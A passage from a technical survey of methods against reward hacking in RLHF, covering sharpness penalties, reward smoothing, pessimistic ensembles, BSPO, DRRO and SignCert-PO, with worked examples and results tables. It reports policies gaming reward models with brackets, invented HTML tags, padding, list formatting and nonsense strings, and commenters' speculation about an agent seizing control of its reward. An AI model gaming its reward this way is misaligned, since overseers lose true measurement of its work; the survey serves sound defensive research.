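One commenter worried that the test favored GAA, because a single token triggered the exploit and GAA penalizes a single token at each position. If two words earned the bonus, GAA would penalize only the more probable one. The penalty would probably alternate between them as each became the top token, but it would be weaker, because sampling the less probable word produces no excess. The post suggests extending GAA to short sequences of tokens, but even that might miss padding, where the gain comes from many ordinary sentences. The commenter recommended repeating the test with separate proxy and gold reward models, as Gao and colleagues had done.

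Another commenter asked whether a difference between two value estimates is a valid advantage for PPO, which normally also uses the rewards that follow a token. GAA has no such rewards for the top token, because the model never continues from it. The penalty therefore works only after the value function has learned that the exploit earns high reward.

### Evidence that exploits are sharp

The author also looked for sharp peaks directly in the network's parameter space. The Hessian, the matrix of an objective's second derivatives, shows the direction in which the objective curves most. The author moved the parameters of trained agents along that direction and measured how the objective changed. The agents had been trained either on plain sentiment or on a reward that added 1.0 for every use of the bonus word.

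Small changes to the weights affected the objective similarly for both kinds of agents. Larger changes lowered it much more for the exploiting agents than for the others. The difference was greatest when only the last layer changed, where the objective dropped sharply in one direction for the exploiting agents and stayed nearly flat for the others. But the unlimited bonus also gave the exploiting agents much more reward to lose, so part of the difference may come from the scale of the reward.

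No one appears to have published a replication of GAA or a direct successor by December 2026. In the closest later work, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the sharpness hypothesis on larger models without citing GAA. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, repeatedly resetting the reference model of the KL penalty to the current policy. To measure sharpness at checkpoints, they perturbed the parameters in 32 random directions and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. After each reset, the gradient grew while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's error relative to a gold model fell together.

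Their theory explains why sharpness should indicate error. Suppose the true rewards of any two similar responses differ by at most $m$. If the proxy scores two similar responses more than $K$ apart, with $K > m$, then part of that gap must be error. When such pairs make up a share $q$ of the pairs a policy produces, the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

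$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2 q,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The argument depends on a true reward that changes smoothly, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for reasoning tasks with one correct answer. The step from flat parameters to stable responses also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have.

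### Penalizing steep gradients

Instead of looking for suspicious tokens, Ackermann and colleagues penalize the squared size of the whole policy gradient. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm computes the gradient at the current parameters and again a tiny step away, and uses the difference to steer toward flatter regions. Both calculations use the same responses, so the extra cost is small. In one mathematics experiment, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

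| Task | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 3B model, win rate against reference answers | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K math, 1.5B model, language-model judge as the reward, true accuracy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K math, 1.5B model, rule-based reward, true accuracy | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Reward hacking was clearest in the runs with a language-model judge. The judge had access to the correct answer, but policies learned to fool it with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. In a run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew as the hacking began. The gradient penalty did more than slow learning, since it also gave the best accuracy with the rule-based reward, and its best learning rate was higher than those of the other methods.

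These results support the sharpness hypothesis better than GAA's experiment does, but they don't show that penalizing individual tokens works. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor an exploit in a flat region. They did not see this happen, but gradient penalties seldom achieved selective control in the simulation by Moya and colleagues.

### Precise plans and broad exploits

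Commenters on the GAA post debated whether bad plans are sharper than good ones. One compared a student who does the math on a test with one who cheats. If both are tired, the honest student's score might drop from 80% to 60%, while the cheater gets caught and drops from 100% to 0%. But a student who is far more capable than the teacher could make mistakes while cheating and still not get caught.

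The author replied that an agent's intelligence doesn't change where the reward and the true objective differ, though it may affect which policies the agent reaches. The commenter gave the example of landing a plane on an aircraft carrier. A pilot who needs ten seconds to react will crash after any late mistake, but one who reacts in a tenth of a second can correct it, so the same plan becomes much less sharp. An agent that can search more policies is also more likely to find a rare exploit that tolerates errors. If this is right, a defense based on sharpness would weaken as models become more capable.

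Another commenter doubted that only bad plans require precision, arguing that some real problems have only complicated, unreliable solutions and that there may be a simple, reliable way to seize control of the reward. The author expected even that exploit to be sharp, in the sense that if it requires five exact actions, a policy that gets four right earns little. A defender of GAA called the preference for simple, reliable plans a heuristic, not a proof. The skeptic predicted that strong regularization would produce either an unintelligent but very robust policy or an exploit with built-in error correction.

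Legitimate work often requires precision, because one wrong character can break a program and one wrong digit can spoil a calculation. GAA could therefore penalize a token for being the only correct one.

### Smoothing the reward

One commenter found GAA "a bit hacky" and suggested changing the reward instead. Training would use the average reward of slightly altered versions of a response,

$$R'(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\big[R(\tau')\big],$$

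where each $\tau'$ is a copy of the response $\tau$ with a few tokens changed. The commenter had earlier entered a contest with a proposal based on the idea that "elaborate ruses are unstable". An exploit that needs many details to be exactly right would lose most of its reward under such changes.

But smoothing would barely affect the exploit in GAA's own experiment, because random changes are unlikely to remove a bonus word that takes only one deliberate change to add. Suppose a 20-token response contains one bonus token, and each altered copy replaces two tokens at random. The bonus token survives in 90% of the copies. A correct 20-token calculation that depends on ten exact tokens survives in only 24% of its copies, so smoothing would hurt it far more than the exploit.

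The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a related difficulty. Researchers proposed ways to make an AI system report what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. One proposal would penalize a reporting model whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. The judges objected that if the system represents the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the representation but may make it describe a very different world. Smoothing over small text edits has the same weakness, since they can also change the meaning greatly.

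An alternative is to perturb the model's parameters instead of its outputs. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the parameters of 30 copies of a language model and score each copy. They then move the original model's parameters toward those of the copies that earned above-average rewards. This favors regions of parameter space where most nearby models do well, and they argue that exploits are rarely found in such regions.

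Qiu and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model to give concise answers, rewarding it only for how closely an answer's length matched that of the shortest correct one. Models trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, even though they had no KL penalty and reached similar rewards. Qiu and colleagues looked for reward hacking only on this task. They offer smoothing as a hypothesis for the difference but have no direct evidence for it.

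## Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Pessimism lowers a reward when the estimate behind it is unreliable, whatever its size, whereas a cap lowers only large rewards. For example, a score of 20 keeps its value if the reward model was trained on many similar responses, while a score of 5 is reduced if the model was trained on none. In principle, this can distinguish an exploit from a breakthrough with the same score, but only if the measured uncertainty is higher for the exploit.

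### Why the highest estimate is often an overestimate

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to check its estimate of that action's value. RLHF has a similar problem, because the reward model usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons while the policy keeps producing new responses.

Estimates can be right on average and still mislead an algorithm that searches for the highest one. Suppose a policy picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses. For 900 of them, the true quality is 3 and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. For the other 100, the true quality is 2 and the error has a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest score is about 4.6 among the 900 and about 9.5 among the 100. The policy will almost always pick one of the worse responses, because the largest positive errors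 occur where the estimates are least reliable.

Pessimistic methods train on a lower confidence bound instead,

$$\tilde r(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) - k\, u(x, y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $u$ its uncertainty and $k$ the degree of caution. With $k = 3$ and the standard deviation as $u$, the two best scores become about 3.1 and 0.5, so the policy usually picks a better response. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) applies the same idea to tasks with many steps. Agents that explore often add a bonus for uncertainty, and the paper's algorithm simply flips the sign of that bonus.

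Pessimism can change the choice even when errors are small. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes two actions, one with a slightly higher estimated reward but much greater uncertainty, and argues that the other is the more reasonable choice. Suppose the first scores 6 with an uncertainty of 3, and the second scores 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5. Ordinary training favors the first. With $k = 1$, the lower bounds are 3 and 4.5, so pessimism favors the second. The same is true for any $k$ above 0.4.

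A short argument explains what this caution buys. Assume that every true reward $r$ lies within $k u$ of its estimate. Let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest bound and $y$ any other response to the same prompt. Then

$$r(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - k\,u(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y) - k\,u(y) \;\ge\; r(y) - 2k\,u(y).$$

Choosing $\hat y$ over $y$ therefore loses at most $2k\,u(y)$ in true reward, a bound that doesn't depend on the exploit's uncertainty, $u(\hat y)$. If the policy maximized $\hat r$ instead, the bound would be $k\,u(y) + k\,u(\hat y)$, so a very uncertain exploit could cause a very large loss. Barla and colleagues make the same distinction for whole policies. A pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, while an ordinary method needs data that cover every policy it might choose.

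### Ensembles of reward models

The lower confidence bound needs a number for $u$, and a standard reward model outputs only a score. One way to get the number is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$ of such an ensemble:

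$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_K).$$

Taking the mean of the ensemble's rewards is not pessimistic, since one member that badly overrates a response can still raise its reward. Taking the minimum, or worst case, is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

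In the eight-response example, suppose five reward models agree on the honest responses but score the exploit 24, 24, 24, 24 and 4. The mean of these scores is 20, as before, and their standard deviation is 8. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.1, starting from an exploit probability of 12.5% and an expected true quality of 2.5. The last column instead uses exploit scores of 21, 20.5, 20, 19.5 and 19, to represent five models with the same flaw.

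| Rule | Exploit's reward | Exploit's new probability | New expected true quality | Exploit's reward with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 44.0% | 1.69 | 20 |
| Median | 24 | 54.0% | 1.39 | 20 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 13.6 | 29.3% | 2.13 | 19.95 |
| Worst case | 4 | 13.7% | 2.60 | 19 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −12 | 3.1% | 2.92 | 19.75 |

Taking the median score does worst because it discards the one correct low score as an outlier. Taking the lowest score ranks an honest response first, and a strong variance penalty nearly eliminates the exploit. None of these rules helps much when the reward models all share the same flaw.

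Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization even at 12,500 samples, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably, so the ensemble did more than slow learning.

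As expected, when labels were noisy, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold if the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean apparently moves the policy toward responses on which the reward models disagree.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a single network with three output layers, because running five reward models takes more compute than running one. This also reduced overoptimization compared with standard PPO. Barla and colleagues apply the worst-case approach to DPO, which has no separate reward model. They train several policies on separate parts of the data, then give each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns to it, apart from a correction factor. The method outperformed ordinary DPO on models with 7 to 34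 billion parameters.

### When every member has the same flaw

The last column of the table has a simple explanation. Split each member's score into

$$R_i(y) = r(y) + b(y) + e_i(y),$$

where $b$ is an error common to all members and $e_i$ is the member's own error. Disagreement measures only the $e_i$. More members can average these away, but $b$ stays in the mean and contributes nothing to the variance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for trained policies. With unbiased reward models, the ensemble's policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce. With a common bias, it approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

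Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that shared errors are a practical problem. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models, giving 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

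Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so each ensemble member's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a different constant. Taking the minimum or median across members then compares scores with different offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on $(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-))^2$ during reward-model training, which pushes the average score of each preferred and rejected pair toward zero.

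Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining. In best-of-$n$ summarization, individual reward models gave an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting model. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and those whose members differed in pretraining reached 90%. The rule for combining rewards mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

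Even the most diverse ensembles failed to prevent several exploits. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Training for factual accuracy instead produced very short summaries with few numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so disagreement between members could not reveal them.

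Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate alike. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward such regions. An ensemble works best against errors that depend on the random seed, but habits such as padding or list-making seem to come from the preference data and the way reward models generalize from it.

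### Uncertainty from one reward model

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. This layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers $\phi$ that represent the response inside the network. A standard measure of uncertainty for such a sum is

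$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1} \phi},$$

where $M$ adds up $\phi_i \phi_i^\top$ over the training data. If the data contain 100 examples along one direction and a single example along another, the uncertainty is 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. AdvPO then trains the policy against the least favorable reward that is still plausible given this uncertainty. It reduced overoptimization in dialogue and summarization without the cost of an ensemble. A measure of this kind has its own blind spot, since an exploit gets a low uncertainty if its representation resembles those of ordinary training responses.

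The reward model can also learn to output its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, replaced the single score with a normal distribution that has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The predicted probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

$$\int \sigma(z)\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(z \mid \mu_1 - \mu_2,\; s_1^2 + s_2^2\right) dz.$$

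A larger $s$ moves this probability toward one half. This improves the fit when the model ranks a pair wrongly and worsens it when the ranking is right, so the model can learn from ordinary preference data where its predictions are uncertain.

Sun and colleagues do not use $s$ itself as the uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of other responses, which for two distributions is

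$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}\right).$$

They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and its win rate against GPT-4o's answers peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. The peak was 49.1% after 640 steps with a standard reward model and 50.3% with the best ensemble. Penalizing by $s$ worked less well in training.

However, penalizing overlap can increase an outlier's lead. Suppose $s$ is 1 for the honest responses in the running example and 8 for the exploit. The exploit's average overlap with the other responses is only 0.16, because its score is far from theirs, while the best honest response has an overlap of 0.44. With the penalty weight of 10 that Sun and colleagues used, the exploit's reward falls to 18.4 and the best honest response's to 0.6, so the exploit's lead grows from 15 to 17.8. The measure can therefore work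 only against exploits whose scores are in the normal range.

### Keeping to responses the reward model knows

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* asks whether the reward model's training data contain anything like a given response. Its method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), works token by token. The reward model keeps its original language-model output and learns to predict the next token in its own training data as well as the reward. Call the predicted probability $\beta(a \mid s)$ for a token $a$ after the text $s$. The value that training uses is

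$$Q_\beta(s, a) = \begin{cases} Q(s, a) & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the rule needs a threshold. As long as the policy uses only supported tokens, their values stay as they were, whereas an ensemble's variance penalty also changes the rewards of familiar responses.

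The researchers checked the premise by comparing the proxy's preferences with a gold model's. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1%, not far above chance, when they contained unsupported ones. In ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as overoptimization began.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. The gold reward kept rising under BSPO, while quality eventually fell under most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four. BSPO also stayed effective at KL divergences where every KL penalty they tried failed. This is good evidence of selective suppression in that setting.

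BSPO assumes that the reward model is accurate wherever it has data. List format appeared in about 8% of the training answers that Eisenstein and colleagues examined, so BSPO would probably treat its tokens as supported and not penalize that exploit. Conversely, an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response at all.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model and need no separate estimate of uncertainty. After ordinary training, they fine-tune the reward model $r$ to minimize

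$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)] + \beta\, L(r),$$

where $\pi_r$ picks the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled responses and $L$ is the error on the preference data. The first two terms lower the scores of responses that the current reward model likes best. The last term resists this wherever the data support the high score. An exploit that no comparison covers can lose its score at little cost, while a habit that raters really did prefer is expensive to mark down.

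They tested the method on summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. A larger language model judged the results against summaries written by people.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, and adding the penalty lowered the win rate by almost 5 points. The policy trained without the penalty was good despite being very far from the starting model, so a large KL divergence is not itself a sign of reward hacking. But the best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary training with a KL penalty. The benefit was larger in a second task, completing film reviews with positive sentiment, where the true reward rose from 91.8 to 98.3.

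### One formula behind the ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ensemble rules from a common starting point. They treat the reward of a response as a distribution $p$ and imagine an adversary who may replace it with a less favorable distribution $q$, at a cost of $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. The adversary's best choice gives the response an effective reward of

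$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

The formula gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large, because the adversary can then change nothing, and it gives the worst case as $\beta$ approaches zero. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the formula gives exactly $\mu - s^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ to the KL coefficient that training already uses, so designers have one fewer setting to tune.

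The exploit's scores of 24, 24, 24, 24 and 4 are far from normally distributed, so the two versions of the formula give different values. At $\beta = 1$ the variance penalty gives −12, lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues call such a value unjustifiable, because no weighting of the five scores could produce it. The exact formula is better founded but protects less in this example, because its value of 5.6 leaves the exploit slightly ahead of the best honest response.

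The recommended penalty can also be very large. A KL coefficient of 0.01 implies $\lambda = 50$, whereas Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in PPO runs. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a tuned $\lambda$ compensates for poorly calibrated uncertainty. Estimating the variance from five ensemble members adds to the problem, since the estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

The second derivation shows that pessimism is a choice and does not follow from uncertainty alone. A Bayesian argument that treats high reward as evidence of success leads to $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of uncertain responses. The minus sign is justified only if the goal is to guard against a bad case.

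### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Guarding against the worst case can be too cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose to guard against regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same rewards. Suppose an adversary may change the scores $\hat r_i$ for one prompt by a total of $\delta$. Standard distributionally robust optimization (DRO) maximizes the worst-case reward, which means maximizing

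$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i,$$

because the adversary does most harm by lowering the score of the most probable response. The regret version (DRRO) instead maximizes

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i).$$

Here the adversary raises the score of a response to which the policy gives little or no probability. To limit the resulting loss, the policy gives some probability to responses that score close to the highest-scoring one and the rest to the highest-scoring one.

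For three responses scored 5, 4 and 1 and a budget $\delta$ of 8, DRO gives each response a probability of one third, regardless of score. DRRO gives them 54%, 42% and 4%. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO earns at least as much true reward as DRO whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly.

An exploit violates that condition. In the running example with a budget of 30, the best DRO policy spreads its probability equally over the top seven responses, so the exploit gets 14%. The best DRRO policy gives the exploit 97%, because it relies on a ranking that puts the exploit first. DRRO is less cautious, which is a disadvantage when the ranking is badly wrong.

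For language models, Wang and colleagues approximate DRRO by adding a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. The budget grows with the KL divergence from the starting model because they expect the reward model to become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. They compared the method with several others on a policy with half a billion parameters. They averaged the results over five runs and used no KL penalty for DRRO.

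| Method | Highest gold reward | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 33.3 |

DRRO reached a higher gold reward than GRPO at a smaller divergence, so it did more than slow learning. Both ensembles and BSPO peaked below plain PPO, contrary to the results in the papers that proposed them. The proxy in this test agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, which may have left few errors for the cautious methods to correct. The researchers also used the gold model to tune DRRO's settings, so its lead might be smaller without one.

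### Good responses can be uncertain too

All of these methods have trouble distinguishing a new kind of good response from an exploit, because the reward model has little data on either. If the response scoring 20 in the running example were a real breakthrough, four ensemble members might correctly score it high and one might not, and using the worst case would still lower its reward to 4. The guarantee from the start of this section is also weak here, because the possible loss of $2k\,u(y)$ is large when the reward of the best response $y$ is uncertain.

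Experiments show that too much caution can hurt performance. When Sun and colleagues used a penalty weight of 50 instead of 10, their policy failed to learn a stable strategy. DRO's low result also suggests this.

More data can reduce this drawback, but a better formula cannot remove it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of theoretical results, notes that an offline agent can only guard against gaps in its dataset's coverage. If the data miss what a good policy would do, no method can reliably find that policy without further assumptions. An agent that can collect more data can fill the gaps instead.

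For RLHF, this suggests training on a cautious reward while sending the most uncertain responses to human raters. The AdvPO paper names such data selection as a direction for future work. A rater's judgment would restore the reward of a breakthrough and confirm the low reward of an exploit. If every reward model overrates an exploit by the same amount, however, it would not appear uncertain and would never reach the raters this way, so some of the responses they check should be chosen at random.

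## Weighting responses by how easily their advantage changes sign

Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), the method of Ono and colleagues, weights each response by how large an error in the reward model it would take to reverse the sign of the response's advantage. If a small error would reverse the sign, the response gets little or even negative weight in the update. Pessimistic methods, by contrast, lower every uncertain reward.

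### Why the sign matters

The method assumes that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which cause the update to make a bad response more likely instead of less likely. In the running example, the exploit has an advantage of +15 but would have −2.5 under a correct reward. The exploit also raises the group mean above the responses scoring 3 and 4, so half of the eight advantages have the wrong sign. SignCert-PO addresses sign errors caused by the reward model, while Kim's median baseline addresses those caused by a noisy group mean.

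Theory for pass-or-fail verifiers partly supports this focus on signs. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO with a verifier that makes random mistakes. Let $J$ be the share of correct responses the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. The average advantage of correct responses is then $J/\sigma$ higher than that of incorrect ones, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Incorrect responses take over if $J$ is negative, but eventually disappear if it is positive, with the verifier's mistakes only slowing this down. For example, a verifier that accepts 70% of correct and 40% of incorrect responses has a $J$ of 0.3, so training should still end at the accuracy a perfect verifier would give. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.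 But the basic analysis gives every incorrect response the same chance of passing, and an exploit that always passes can spread even if the verifier rejects most other incorrect responses.

An advantage with the wrong sign can also help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that, for simple policies trained with exact gradients, training on the true reward can stall arbitrarily long near a mediocre response if the policy produces that response more often than the best one. The mediocre response is better than average, so its correct advantage is positive. If a reward model wrongly scores it below average, training moves the policy away from it, and the true reward can then rise faster.

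### The certified radius

Like AdvPO, SignCert-PO uses the numbers (features) in the reward model's last hidden layer. If $h_j$ lists them for response $j$, the score is $r_j = w^\top h_j + b$, with learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Subtracting the group mean cancels the constant, so the advantage is

$$A_j = w^\top (h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. Now suppose the correct weights are $w + \delta$. The advantage changes by $\delta^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. For an error of length $\epsilon$, this change is largest when $\delta$ points along $h_j - \bar h$ or directly against it, and it then has magnitude $\epsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$. The sign can therefore flip once $\epsilon$ reaches

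$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

This is the certified radius, which equals the length of $w$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and the response's deviation from the group. The radius is large if the response differs from the others mainly in features that affect the reward model's score, and small if it differs mainly in features that barely affect the score.

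SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with the worst value that an error of length $\epsilon$ could produce, which means the lowest value for a positive advantage and the highest for a negative one:

$$\tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right) A_j.$$

The method subtracts $\epsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$ from the advantage's magnitude. This weight moves an uncertain negative advantage toward zero, whereas a pessimistic reward would make it more negative.

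The right $\epsilon$ depends on the scale of the reward model, so Ono and colleagues set it to a quantile of the radii in the current batch. With a quantile of 0.4, 40% of the responses have a radius below $\epsilon$ and get negative weights. The update therefore lowers the probability of those with positive advantages and raises the probability of those with negative ones. This makes the method very sensitive to small changes in advantages near zero. If $\epsilon$ is 1 and the feature distance is 3, an advantage just above 0 becomes about −3 and one just below 0 becomes about +3.

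Guarding against the worst case leads to negative weights, but they are hard to justify by probability. In an appendix, Ono and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that treats the weights as normally distributed around $w$. The probability that a sign is wrong is then at most one half, so reversing it is never more likely to be right than keeping it. Unlike SignCert-PO, this version needs the reward model's training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that multiplies each advantage by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, so it never reverses a sign.

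### Large advantages get more trust

At the same feature distance, a larger advantage means a larger radius. Suppose the exploit in the running example and the response scoring 1 are both at a distance of 3 from the group mean, and $\epsilon$ is 1.

| Response | Advantage | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | +15 | 5 | 0.8 | +12 |
| Scoring 1 | −4 | 1.33 | 0.25 | −1 |

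The exploit's advantage is 3.75 times the other one in magnitude before weighting and 12 times afterwards. A cap at 5 would reduce this ratio by cutting the exploit's advantage by two thirds and leaving the other unchanged.

SignCert-PO discounts an extreme exploit only if its features are also extreme. In the next table, the exploit moves further from the group mean while the honest responses stay at a distance of 3. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.1, starting from an exploit probability of 12.5% and an expected true quality of 2.5. The best honest response has an advantage of exactly 0, which the calculation leaves unchanged.

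| Exploit's feature distance | Weight | Exploit's new advantage | Exploit's new probability | New expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | +15 | 44.0% | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +12 | 31.2% | 2.01 |
| 10 | 0.33 | +5 | 18.3% | 2.38 |
| 20 | −0.33 | −5 | 7.6% | 2.70 |

At a distance of 20, the update does about as well as an update on the correct reward. Part of the improvement comes from the honest responses scoring 3 and 4, whose slightly negative advantages become positive again under the weighting. In a group without an exploit, the same reversal could reinforce responses that really are slightly below average.

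Ono and colleagues expect verbose or template-like exploits to have unusual features and therefore small radii, but this depends on the reward model. If the reward model strongly rewards list formatting, a response that differs from the others mainly by being a list lies close to the direction of $w$, so it has a large radius and keeps nearly all of its advantage. The weighting would also downweight a breakthrough with unusual features as it would an exploit.

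One benefit of the radius over rules that flag outliers within a group is that an exploit does not start to look trustworthy just because it is common. When several responses use the same exploit, the group mean moves toward them, which shrinks their advantages and feature distances by the same factor and leaves their radius unchanged. The quantile limits this benefit. If the quantile is 0.4 and exploits with equally small radii make up more than 40% of the batch, then $\epsilon$ equals their radius, their weight is 0, and the update no longer makes them less likely.

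Ono and colleagues simulated conditions that favor the method. The policy chooses among eight actions, two of which are exploits with the highest advantages. The proxy gives a weight of 1.0 to each of the three features that honest actions use and 0.4 to each of the three that exploits use, although the true weight of each exploit feature is −0.1. To score highest with such low weights, the exploits need very large feature values, which give them small radii. Ordinary training converged on the exploits, while SignCert-PO suppressed them and achieved the highest true reward. If the proxy had also given the exploits' features a weight of 1.0, the radius would have separated exploits from honest actions much less clearly.

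### One worst case for all responses

SignCert-PO imagines a different error for each response. The more usual approach in robust optimization is to look for a single error that hurts the whole policy most. Ono and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected reward for a prompt is then

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}\big[(w+\delta)^\top h + b\big] = \mathbb{E}[r] - \epsilon\, \lVert \mathbb{E}[h] \rVert.$$

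The worst error points opposite to the policy's average features. If $u$ is the unit vector along that average, the update is equivalent to ordinary training on the reward $r_j - \epsilon\, u^\top h_j$. The penalty therefore depends only on a response's component along $u$. Two responses with the same component get the same penalty, even if a tiny error would change the sign of one's advantage and only a huge error would change the sign of the other's.

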